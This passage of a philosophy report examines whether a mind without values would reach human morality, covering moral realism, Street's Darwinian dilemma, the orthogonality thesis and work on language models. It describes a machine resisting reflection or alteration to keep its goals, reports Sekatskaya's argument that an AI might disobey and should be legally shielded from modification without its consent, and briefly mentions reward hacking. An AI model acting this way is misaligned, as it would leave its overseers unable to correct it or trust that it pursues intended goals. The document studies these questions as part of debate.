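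The 99.9% figure is a proportion of cases, not of societies, and many of the cases came from the same society or the same ethnographer. The ethnographers were often outsiders who wrote down what interested them. Words such as "brave" and "fair" already imply approval, so a record that describes an act as brave is unlikely to add that everyone despised it. The researchers looked for seven behaviours that their theory predicted, so they could not find out how much of each society's morality consisted of other rules, such as those about food, sex or the gods.

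In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work by using a computer to count morally relevant words in records from 196 more societies. They again found most of the seven in most places. Counting words makes it practical to study many societies, but it is a less precise guide to what people approve of than reading the records.

Studies that question people directly show both agreement and variation. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported 70,000 responses from 42 countries to dilemmas about a runaway trolley. On average, about 80% of people would divert it from five workers towards one, but only about half would push a man in front of it to save the five. The ranking held across countries, although the percentages varied considerably. The volunteers had all found the same website, so they may have been more alike than the populations of their countries. In a 2016 study,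 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in ten societies, most of them small and traditional, about others who did harm on purpose or by accident. Intent made an enormous difference to people's judgments in Los Angeles, but much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

Even if everyone agreed on the seven rules, that would not show that they would still agree after unlimited reflection. Like health and wealth, the rules are useful to people with very different final values. They also give no guidance when they conflict, as when helping your brother means cheating your neighbour, and "help your group" doesn't cover toddlers in other groups. The bravery a society praises may be bravery in raiding a neighbouring village.

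### How different are human hearts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has turned this into a problem for Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky believes that human value is fragile, and that a future shaped by anything without detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, a very powerful mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might fill the universe with one superb experience, repeated forever. The general worry is that two sets of values can lead to the same choices in ordinary life but completely different choices for someone with the power to rearrange galaxies.

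Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as to aliens and machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with a blissful life inside a simulation. If they would still think so on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning they are much like a paperclip maximizer to him. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, read the same books and give to the same charities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

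One could reply that all humans would converge on the same values if they reflected. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky thinks that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its values, so a mind tidying up its values could end up with almost any. Human values are untidy too, and different people start with different ones. Taken far enough, this argument implies that you should distrust everyone, even yourself after reading a moving book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, but he asks what keeps the argument from reaching it. He thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer.

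The answer depends on how the values differ, which a simple model can illustrate. (The model is this report's, not Carlsmith's.) Anna has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness, *x*, and novelty, *y*. She values the result at √(*xy*), so each is worthless to her without the other, and she would spend 50 on each. Now suppose someone else takes charge and values the result at *x*^*a* × *y*^(1 − *a*). That person spends 100*a* on happiness and the rest on novelty, and the outcome is worth 100 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) to Anna.

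| Weight *a* on happiness | Spent on happiness | Spent on novelty | Worth to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Anna herself) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Anna loses about 2% of what she could have had if the other person's emphasis differs modestly from hers, and loses everything only if that person leaves out something she can't do without. Yudkowsky's examples are all of this drastic kind, a complaint Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. If people differ mostly in emphasis, Yudkowsky can fear aliens and still trust his neighbours. But Carlsmith's friends who don't mind repetition have a weight of 1, so Yudkowsky can't assume that human differences are always mild.

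A reader of Carlsmith's essay also objected that if it is bad for us whenever the world gains powerful beings with different values, then population growth is bad for each of us too, since every new person has their own values. Yet hardly anyone would rather share the planet with 800 million people than with 8 billion. We trade with strangers, learn from them and live under the same laws, and none of them has the power to reshape the universe alone. Carlsmith agrees that much of the danger comes from imagining a single mind with total power. Human societies have never depended on everybody having the same values, and they try to prevent any citizen from becoming a dictator.

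In his next essay, Carlsmith adds that human morality already includes views about how to treat those who don't share it. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He thinks that if you woke up in a peaceful civilisation devoted to paperclips, you should mostly leave it alone too, even if you could put the metal to much better use.

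This partly answers the reader who worried about guns. No neutral party will judge between humans and Pebblesorters, and the Pebblesorters may have no rule about sparing creatures who don't sort. But people who act on their own morality have a reason not to scatter heaps just because they can. Carlsmith also thinks that preventing serious harm can justify crossing someone else's boundaries, so a human who agreed with him would usually leave the Pebblesorters' heaps alone but would run through one to reach the toddler.

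## Could a mind without values discover moral facts and act on them?

A human who runs through a heap of pebbles to reach a toddler acts on a morality that Pebblesorters don't share. Moral realists think she is also right, and that this fact doesn't depend on what either species cares about. If so, a mind with no values of its own might discover it.

A mind without values would have to reach moral knowledge by reasoning and then act on that knowledge. An externalist can accept that it would learn what is right but deny that it would act on it.

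### Truths that nobody has observed

Mathematics is the realist's best precedent for discovering facts by reasoning alone. Nobody has observed that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the perfect reasoner could prove it as Euclid did. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, none of them divides the result, since each leaves a remainder of 1. The result must therefore have a prime factor that isn't on the list. For example, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The reasoner could also learn what is possible, for instance that there couldn't be any married bachelors, which a survey couldn't establish even if it found none.

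Many realists think that moral facts aren't physical and don't cause anything. The same seems true of facts about numbers, but we don't conclude that nobody can know them. Human brains evolved to find food and raise children, yet people use them to prove theorems that never helped anyone do either. Some moral beliefs seem equally useless for survival. Many people think that a child's pain matters just as much if the child is far away, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Realists say that people worked these things out with the same general intelligence they use in mathematics.

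Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that people can know moral truths by reason alone, as they know mathematical ones, once they overcome their biases. Huemer thinks this is why so many societies have turned against slavery and torture. On this view, a cleverer mind should do better, and one with no human loyalties might do better still. The perfect reasoner would not be biased by owning slaves or belonging to a tribe. If it fully understood what being hit by a train would be like for the toddler, it might simply see that this would be bad.

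A moral realist can fairly ask why a mind that is so good at discovering other truths would miss moral ones. We can imagine a brilliant mind that does, but that doesn't show such a mind is likely. We can also imagine one that knows all of biology and still denies evolution, and we wouldn't expect to meet it.

One possible answer is that consistency rules out more in mathematics than in morality. Someone who claims there is a largest prime will eventually contradict herself, and a perfect reasoner avoids contradictions. But Chappell (2012), a moral realist, accepts in *Knowing What Matters* that aliens who think suffering is good could be perfectly consistent, though he thinks they are wrong. The reasoner could reject every inconsistent morality and still have many left.

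### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Perhaps the reasoner could choose among them by intuition, as many realists think people do. But human intuitions have a history. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how that history could have led people to the moral truth. Her argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
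2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with moral truth, or that it pushed people towards the truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our moral beliefs are probably false.
4. If realists say that it pushed people towards the truth, they are offering a scientific explanation of our values, and a poor one.

For step 1, Street points out that nearly everyone thinks helping one's children is worth doing, while hardly anyone thinks a person's kindness is a reason to punish him. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to do something would have run off cliffs and left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street allows that culture and reflection also shape our judgments. She thinks selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's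 urge to feed its chicks, and that these tendencies influenced the judgments people later put into words.

In step 3, Street compares people to sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They might land there, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. One objection is that people can reflect on their values, as sailors can use a compass. Street answers that we can only test one value against others, so if evolution distorted all of them, the values we test with are distorted too.

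In step 4, the realist says that people evolved to recognise what they have reason to do because this ability helped them survive. Parfit suggested that humans were selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street thinks a better explanation is that evolution favoured these judgments for the behaviour they prompted. A hand jerks back from a hot stove, and a Venus flytrap closes on an insect, because these responses helped earlier organisms survive or reproduce. Similarly, a mother who judges that she ought to feed her baby is more likely to feed it, and the baby is more likely to live, whether or not her judgment is true.

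This explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention moral truth. It is also clearer, since a creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but failing to notice a moral fact causes no such physical harm. And it covers the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse than one's own group. An ability to perceive moral truth could hardly explain that tendency, since many people now think it is a mistake.

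Anti-realists escape the dilemma, because if moral truth depends on what people value, it is no coincidence that the two match. Street counts a view like Yudkowsky's as anti-realist too, because creatures with different values could tie their own word to those values, and there would be no independent standard for judging whose word was better. In a reply quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, Timothy Williamson asks why this should show that the two groups aren't both stating mind-independent truths. Perhaps they are, but a neutral mind that learned both sets of truths would still have to decide what to do about the toddler.

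### What realists say back

Some realists defend the explanation that Street rejects in step 4. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. David Enoch suggested in 2010 that evolution could have led people to moral truths without anybody perceiving them. If survival is generally good, and selection favoured creatures who valued survival, then their values would roughly match the truth.

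In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists have a tenable answer to Street whether a particular normative claim is true or false. For example, if pain is bad, then evolution led people to a true belief by making them think so. If it isn't, then people are badly wrong about value, and a theory is not at fault for implying that they are.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, sets out the common objection that Street's argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. It seems much stranger to say that our attitudes determine what the evidence supports than to say that they determine what is worth doing. Street could accept the stranger conclusion, but many people who find her argument attractive would rather not.

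Chappell rejects the demand behind Street's dilemma, which is to explain why our moral beliefs are reliable without taking any of them for granted. Parfit compared this to a despot's order to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. You couldn't do it, but the clock might still be right. Chappell says that since we believe kindness is good, we can conclude that the evolutionary pressures that made people kind pushed us in a good direction.

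Street objects that this is like insisting, with no independent evidence, that you have won the New York lottery, because the realist claims to have found the one true morality among countless consistent ones. Chappell answers that a lottery player should think each ticket equally likely to win because a chance process picks the winner. No chance process picked the moral truth, so he need not think that pain is as likely to be good as bad. He admits that people were lucky to end up with minds that recognise that pain is bad, but says this is no reason to distrust those minds now.

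Chappell's reply seems to me the best of these for defending what people already believe, but it requires them to start with some belief about morality.

### Nothing to start from

Freedom from evolution's distorting influence wouldn't be enough for a mind to discover moral facts, though it might seem to put that mind in a better position than ours. Street compares this influence to wind and tide pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. Without them, the boat still won't get there unless someone on board has an idea of where Bermuda is, and a mind that didn't evolve would likewise need some idea of what is moral.

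Chappell makes this point against Parfit, who thought it would be a problem for realism if evolution had produced most of our moral beliefs, and argued that it hadn't. Chappell replies that some other natural cause must then have produced them, and that a moral "blank slate" would have no basis for trusting one cause over another. Chappell's *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) returns to the subject and quotes Parfit's answer that we can't make the same assumption about every possible cause. If Chappell is right, the neutral mind gains nothing by not having evolved. Any moral beliefs it had would come from its engineers or from an accident, and we would still have to explain why they should match the moral facts.

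The replies to Street don't help the neutral mind either, since Enoch's starts from the belief that survival is good and Chappell's from the belief that kindness is. The lottery is also a more serious problem for the neutral mind than for us. If it thinks every consistent morality is equally likely, it can't pick one, but if it starts out thinking that pain is more likely to be bad than good, it already agrees with humans about something important.

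Chappell thinks a mind should start out disposed to accept *modus ponens*, learn from experience and provisionally treat pain as bad, because the ways of thinking that fit the facts about reasons include these dispositions. On his view, a mind without the last disposition could reason with perfect consistency and still be irrational. This position is coherent, but it defends moral realism by including a moral starting point in the definition of a rational mind. It gives no reason to expect that a mind without that starting point would acquire it by thinking.

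The realist's most promising answer is that the mind could learn from feeling. Realists such as Nagel and Parfit can say that pain is bad because of what it is like, so a mind that had never felt pain might lack the relevant evidence. If it let itself feel agony for a minute, it might see at once that agony is bad. It would then only need to notice that the toddler's agony is no different in kind from its own.

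This could well work if the mind can feel pain as we do. But a creature that hates its own agony already wants it to stop, and it didn't get this desire by reasoning. The step from its own agony to the toddler's is also disputed, since an egoist can admit that the two pains feel exactly alike and still care only about his own. A mind that can't feel anything couldn't begin this reasoning, because it has no pain of its own to start from.

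### Can realism survive permanent disagreement?

If the neutral mind never found the moral facts, or if it and the Pebblesorters disagreed with us forever, many philosophers would take this as proof that there are no such facts. Hassan calls their view the Convergence Thesis, which says that realism is false if moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, informed and willing to change their minds. He lists Smith and Parfit among the many who have argued for it, and says Sarah McGrath denies it.

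Moral realism doesn't imply that every rational mind would find the moral truth. Realists say that there are moral truths independent of human attitudes. Most add that people can know some of them, but Hassan treats this as optional. A truth can exist without being discoverable. For example, Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but no amount of reasoning will now tell us how many.

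Few realists would be happy with moral facts that were that hard to discover. If other people couldn't recognise moral truths even in ideal conditions, Parfit asked, "How could we be so special?" Chappell replies by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. If your thermometer and mine give different readings, one is probably faulty, and I should wonder whether it is mine. But if aliens approve of pain and have made no error in their reasoning, that isn't evidence of an error in mine, because they started from different assumptions. They show me that a consistent alternative to my view exists, which I could have learned by imagining them. It would be odd if my knowledge that pain is bad depended on whether such aliens exist.

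This answers Parfit's worry about aliens, but a realist who takes this line has to stop expecting a neutral mind to confirm human morality. If such a mind doesn't confirm it, the realist has to treat that as a fault in the mind.

Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. Huemer thinks that if divergence would be evidence against realism, convergence must be evidence for it. Hassan replies that people often come to agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In a 1930s experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only seemed to move. They described its movement very differently at first, but their descriptions grew more alike when they had to give them in front of the group. Members of a football team also agree on a shirt colour because they need to match, not because that colour is correct.

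Philosophers disagree about moral realism. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Among atheists, 59% were realists. Not all realists predict that a mind without values would agree with us. Chappell, for example, thinks there is no guarantee that it would.

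### Knowing without caring

On the externalist view, the neutral mind could learn that it ought to rescue the toddler and still not care. Carlsmith compares moral facts, on this view, to the batting averages of minor-league baseball players, because you can know all of them without caring about them.

Other realists think that anyone who fully understood a moral fact would be moved by it. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing kind of realism, and the kind people usually hope for. In Plato's story, the prisoners who leave the cave and see the Good are moved by what they see. But Carlsmith can't see how this would work. Facts normally move people who already want something, as news of a fire moves people who want to live. A moral fact would have to give a motive to a mind that had none, and he thinks defenders of this view should admit that nobody has even a rough account of how this could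 happen.

They could reply that being rational includes responding to reasons, and that Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays fails to do this. But in this sense of "rational", which is also Chappell's, a mind could be good at proofs without being rational.

Motivational internalism doesn't help either. If it is true, a mind that nothing can move lacks the moral knowledge as well as the motive.

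An engineer could avoid the difficulty by building a mind that wants to do what is right *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be right. This is the nearest thing to a neutral judge that makes sense, since it has no prior preference for toddlers or heaps and will act on any moral fact it discovers. Smith complained in 1994 that people motivated only in this way make a fetish of morality. A good father pulls his daughter off the track because he loves her, without first checking that it is right, whereas the neutral judge has to check because it has no other reason to act.

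But this mind has one final value, so it isn't empty. Its engineer gave it that value and could just as easily have built a mind that wanted to do whatever is p-right.

### The robot and the envelope

Carlsmith describes a robot that works much like this. Its designers built it to assume that a platinum chest somewhere inside Mount Everest holds an envelope with a method for ranking every world the robot could bring about. The robot aims to make the world rank as high as possible. It predicts the result of each action it could take, scores those results by its best guess about the method, and picks the action with the highest score. It may have something like intuitions, which it treats as evidence about the method.

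The robot may discover that its intuitions came from a process with no connection to the envelope, which would leave it with no idea what the envelope says. Street thinks that if moral realism is true, our own intuitions came from a process with no connection to the moral facts. The robot may instead discover, after years of geology and digging, that there is probably no envelope.

A little arithmetic shows how differently these discoveries affect it. (The numbers are an illustration added here.) Suppose that the envelope, if it exists, ranks either rescuing the toddler or leaving her one point above the alternative. Let *q* be the robot's probability that the envelope exists, and *r* its probability that an existing envelope favours rescue. The expected advantage of rescuing her is

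*q* × [*r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × (−1)] = *q* × (2*r* − 1)

| The robot's situation | *q* | *r* | Expected advantage of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the envelope, fairly sure what it says | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nearly sure there is no envelope | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0008 |
| Sure of the envelope, no idea what it says | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certain there is no envelope | 0 | – | 0 |

A robot that is nearly sure there is no envelope will still rescue the toddler, because 0.0008 is greater than zero. Carlsmith has met philosophers who reason this way. Like Yudkowsky's blank slate of 1999, they act as if something matters, although they think probably nothing does.

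But a robot that is certain of the envelope and can't guess its contents has no preference about the toddler. It does have a reason to keep digging, since finding the envelope would let it choose correctly. If it can't both dig and rescue her, it will dig. Carlsmith imagines the robot finding nothing in Everest, then asking for money to find out whether platinum chests could be hidden in curled-up extra dimensions.

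If the mind became certain that there was no envelope, it could only ask what would be written in the envelope if the envelope didn't exist. It wouldn't fall back on its intuitions, as a person might. It might stop working, or do whatever its program does when options are tied.

Carlsmith doubts that most people are like the robot. He imagines that he and a friend have learned for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, and that they then find a deer struggling to escape from barbed wire. They want it to be free. He thinks they would cut their hands getting it out, and that the lack of such facts would make no difference. He admits that imagining this is weak evidence about how his mind works, and that some philosophers may be like the robot. But he seems right about most people.

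### What if the truth is about helium?

The robot might also find the envelope and read something no human would have guessed. Carlsmith asks whether the true morality could be wholly alien to us. For example, everyone's overriding duty might be to produce as much helium as possible, or to eat a prime number of bricks every other Tuesday. If the duty were to produce helium, morally perceptive aliens would be horrified to see humans waste their lives on love and music.

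Whether this is possible depends on which view of morality is correct:

| View | Could humans be required to make helium, whatever they care about? | If so, would they see the point once they understood everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, with knowledge that need not motivate | Yes | Perhaps never |
| Realism, with full understanding that always motivates | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-realism, on which duties depend on what a person would want after ideal reflection | No | The question doesn't arise |

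Carlsmith is most troubled by the first row. He imagines waking up caged in hell, where demons tell him that his punishment is just. If full understanding would convince him that they are right, or show him that he ought to escape, he can at least expect to agree with the answer. But in the first row, it could be true that he should stay in his cage even though no amount of wisdom would let him see why. A reader replied that, in that position, he would conclude that his own motives were defective and try to repair them. That is consistent, but it asks a person to change his motives to serve something he sees no good in, even after he has understood everything there is to understand.

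Chappell would say that we needn't take seriously the idea that the moral facts are about helium. We can reasonably be more confident that torturing people is wrong than we are of any philosophical principle that implies otherwise, and the same goes for leaving toddlers in front of trains. This is a sensible reply for a human, but our confidence comes from starting points that the neutral judge doesn't have. If the moral facts really were about helium, the judge would have no reason to resist them. It would leave the toddler on the track and go to make helium, and in doing so it would agree with the moral facts. People who would switch it off at that point wanted a judge that agreed with them about the toddler, and they should have built that into it from the start.

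## Would an artificial mind built without human values arrive at them?

If a machine would come to care about toddlers on its own, engineers wouldn't have to build that concern into it. Yudkowsky wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments* partly to oppose two hopes of this kind.

Yudkowsky argues that no moral argument is compelling in itself. Whether an argument persuades depends on the mind that hears it, and an engineer could always build a mind that it would not persuade. He is responding to the hope that some moral principle is so compelling that any sufficiently advanced artificial mind must accept it without being programmed to. He mentions the novelist John C. Wright, who spent tens of pages at the climax of a science-fiction trilogy setting out a morality that was supposed to persuade any AI.

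The other hope is that a machine will find virtue by itself if its flawed makers don't impose their wishes on it. Yudkowsky once shared this hope and is gentler about it, but he says it rests on a misunderstanding of freedom. His view that the code *is* the machine suggests why. A woman who throws off a strict upbringing still has her affections and sense of fairness, and may live better by them. A machine has no such self underneath its program, so if its engineers leave out their own wishes, its behaviour will depend on whatever else they put in, including their mistakes.

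Both answers count against the view that a machine will turn out good however its makers build it. But people who hold the first hope usually have in mind very intelligent machines that somebody might really build. They could accept that an engineer could rig a machine to reject every argument, and still expect a brilliant one to see that it should pull a toddler off a railway track.

### Bostrom's thesis

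Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not bring any particular values with it. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". For example, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

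Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Much of the thesis's strength comes from this narrow definition. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, so he isn't a counterexample. The thesis could also hold if there were objective moral facts that everyone who fully understood them would act on, because a superb planner might lack the ability to understand them. Nor does the thesis depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. If some beliefs can, a strong enough desire to count sand might outweigh them, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without forming them.

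The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might soon reduce its own intelligence.

A moral realist can accept all of this and still call the sand-counter irrational. But people often also treat the thesis as a prediction about future machines, which requires different evidence.

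| The claim | What would support it | Does the argument about possible minds support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A highly intelligent machine could lack human values | A description of one that involves no contradiction | Yes |
| Highly intelligent machines are likely to lack human values | Facts about who will build them, how and for what purpose | No |
| Present methods produce machines that lack human values | Studies of the machines that engineers have built | No |

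There are far more alien goals than human ones, but that alone doesn't show that an artificial mind would probably have alien goals, because engineers don't choose minds at random. A calculation that Heylighen (2026) uses for another purpose in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* illustrates this. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 500 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nearly every page that people print makes sense, because writers don't choose their words at random.

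Bostrom says the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that we may be able to predict a machine's goals from what its designers want, or from a human brain if they copied one. But he also thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with values like ours. This claim about engineering was a reasonable guess in 2012, but engineers have since built very capable systems by training them on human writing, a method poorly suited to giving a machine such a simple goal.

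Bostrom gives a better reason to expect that a machine with alien goals would keep them. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. If the sand-counter foresaw that a month of moral reflection would make it care about toddlers instead of sand, it would have a reason to skip the reflection. There are exceptions, since a machine might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or its engineers might have given it a wish to become compassionate. He also notes that people let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. A machine with equally unclear goals might drift too, though not necessarily towards caring about toddlers.

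### Heylighen's case against separating values from intelligence

Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns by predicting the next words in billions of texts that people wrote.
2. People mostly write things their readers will find morally acceptable, so these texts contain human values as well as human knowledge.
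3. A model that continues a text in a probable way will therefore usually continue it in an acceptable way.
4. So a language model's intelligence isn't separate from its values.

A model is far more likely to complete "Killing innocent people is…" with "evil" than with "OK". Heylighen also imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and he puts the probability that the model would suggest using human flesh as raw material at zero.

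The first step is correct. The second is only generally true, because people also write propaganda and speeches for villains, and a model that predicts text well has to predict those too. Which continuations are probable therefore depends on whose words the model is continuing. Completing the sentence about killing also shows only that the model can predict what people will say, and an anthropologist who didn't care about morality could do the same.

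The fourth step seems too strong. After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They could presumably reward cruel answers instead, without erasing what the model has learned about trains. A probability of zero is also hard to reconcile with the reward hacking that Heylighen himself describes, in which a system earns its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted.

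Even if all four steps were sound, they would only tell us about minds that learn from human text, so the sand-counter would still be possible. Heylighen has a more ambitious argument against it, based on what researchers call the frame problem:

1. A mind that acts in the real world faces far too many possible sequences of events to examine them all. Even in chess, 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.
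2. It must therefore pick out what is relevant before it starts to calculate.
3. Values do this picking out. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without working out what the poison would do.
4. So a mind that kept its values separate from its intelligence, and judged every step only by one final goal, would never finish thinking.

The first two steps are right, and the third is an insight into how animals think. But the values a mind needs to determine what is relevant don't have to be human. A Pebblesorter walking along a beach would notice the pebbles and ignore the sunset. A mind with a single final goal also doesn't have to calculate every consequence for that goal. A mother who wants above all to save her child doesn't consider 10⁸⁸ sequences before running to the track, and a sand-counter could also rely on habits and rules of thumb.

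Game-playing programs already work this way. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, learned which moves were worth considering, while its only goal was to win. Heylighen would answer that Go is a closed world, and that a machine with a single goal could never cope with weather, people and software bugs. He may be right that it would need many subordinate values. But the sand-counter could value dry weather and working software because they help it count, without needing to value toddlers.

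Heylighen's account of where values come from also gives little reason to expect human values in a machine that didn't get them from people. He thinks living things have values because they must keep themselves alive and natural selection eliminated those that did it badly. A machine has no such history, so it has no values of its own, only preferences it acquires from human texts and feedback. Without those, nothing in his account would make it care about the child on the track.

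### Two routes to a shared morality

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes two ways AI might come to share our morality without being forced to. One depends on moral realism. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all discover them, just as they could all prove the same theorem. Sekatskaya thinks this would give us a decent chance of agreeing with machines, but no guarantee, because we don't know how anyone discovers moral truths and because a free agent can recognise a duty and ignore it. She adds that a machine that discovered the moral truth might have to disobey us if we had told it to do something wrong. Realists face the same problems here as they do with any mind that starts without values.

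Convergent evolution is the other way an artificial mind might arrive at human values. Sharks and dolphins evolved the same streamlined shape separately, because both have to move quickly through water. Sekatskaya suggests that certain norms might likewise suit any intelligent creatures that live together. A species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out, so we should expect social species to have a rule against it.

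This argument works only if machines face the same problems that shaped human morality, and they may not. Humans grow up slowly, are easy to kill, and can't copy themselves. A machine that can restore itself from a backup has less reason to want a rule against killing. The rule also protects only members of one's own group, so a society of machines could follow it and still leave the toddler on the track. Sekatskaya accepts that this route works only while cooperation benefits everyone involved, which makes it much like a bargain.

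She doesn't expect machines to start from nothing, though. She thinks they could get an initial moral sense from human writing and from their training, and then asks why a superintelligent machine that can rewrite itself wouldn't delete it. Her answer uses a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make you stop caring about babies. You would refuse the pill even if someone offered you a reward, because you care about babies now. She argues that a machine would keep its moral sense for the same reason, on these conditions:

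- It is a free agent, which acts for reasons and develops its own character over time.
- It identifies wholeheartedly with its moral sense and doesn't regard it as a restraint.
- The law protects it from people who would alter it without its consent, so that it can claim for itself the autonomy it has learned to value.

The last condition rests on the claim that agents won't willingly keep norms that others use to suppress them. This is plausible for a machine that values its autonomy as people do, but a sand-counter wouldn't resent its owners. It would want legal rights only if they helped it count. The pill argument is persuasive, but it applies to any values. A Pebblesorter would refuse a pill that made it care about babies and forget about primes. Sekatskaya's conditions might help a machine keep human values, but they don't explain how a machine that lacks those values would acquire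 them.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes three conditions for saying that a machine has an ethics of its own. The machine must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what is right by those principles, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models fail these conditions because their apparent moral judgments come from predicting text and from their training.

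Lu thinks that if some moral claims are true for everyone, a machine that met the conditions could come to agree with us on some of them. It would reflect using standards that aren't specific to humans, such as coherence and testing a principle against counterexamples. Lu points out that people from different cultures can reach similar conclusions when they share evidence and ways of reasoning. But those people also share a human nature, and the coherent Caligula passes any test of coherence. A machine that meets Lu's second condition, that it intends to do what is right, also already has a final value that the sand-counter lacks.

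Lu expects the agreement to end once machines far surpass us, and calls the moral divergence between humans and superintelligence "inevitable and ultimate", because such a machine would have none of our biases, could compare more moral theories than we can, and might invent moral concepts that we couldn't follow. If there are things about ethics that we don't know, it would certainly know some of them. But expertise doesn't require rejecting everything that beginners believe. Mathematicians understand numbers far better than children do, and they still think that 7 + 5 = 12. Similarly, a superintelligence might have moral views about galaxies that we couldn't understand and still pull a toddler off a railway track. Lu also says that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, in which case we could expect it to disagree with us only where we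 are wrong.

### Why language models don't settle it

A language model asked whether to pull a toddler off a railway track will almost certainly answer yes. This is no evidence that a mind without values would agree with us, because developers trained the model on an enormous number of texts by people who think that children's lives matter, then trained it further towards answers that people approve of.

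If more capable models turned out to have more similar values, and all of them had learned from much the same human writing, the more capable ones might just have absorbed more of what is in it. That would be a simpler explanation than convergence, the idea that minds agree more about values as they become more intelligent.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested whether models come to agree by arguing. They collected 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided readers most. Three models, all since superseded, debated the posts in pairs for up to four rounds. In each round, both models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time, then read each other's. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change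 their minds just to agree.

| The pair | Agreed in the first round | How often each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed on another 29% of the posts after the first round, and never agreed on the remaining 17.4%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of the thousand debates, so nearly all the changes were Gemini's. At least some of the agreement came from the format of the debate rather than the strength of the arguments. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen made the models speak in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed readily to what others had already said, and its verdicts depended heavily on who spoke first.

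Models can disagree about morality even when they have all learned from human writing, and they can reach agreement for reasons unrelated to the truth. The dilemmas were hard, so the models might still agree about an easier case, such as a toddler on a track. None of the models started without human values, so we can't infer from their agreement or disagreement what a mind without them would conclude.

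### What a real test would need

A real test would need a machine that could reason about people without having absorbed their opinions. Removing books on ethics from its training wouldn't be enough, because people also express approval and disapproval in novels, news reports and words like "cruel". Engineers might instead teach it mathematics, physics and physiology, or let it learn in a simulated world. It could then work out how a train would injure a child without having read that this is terrible.

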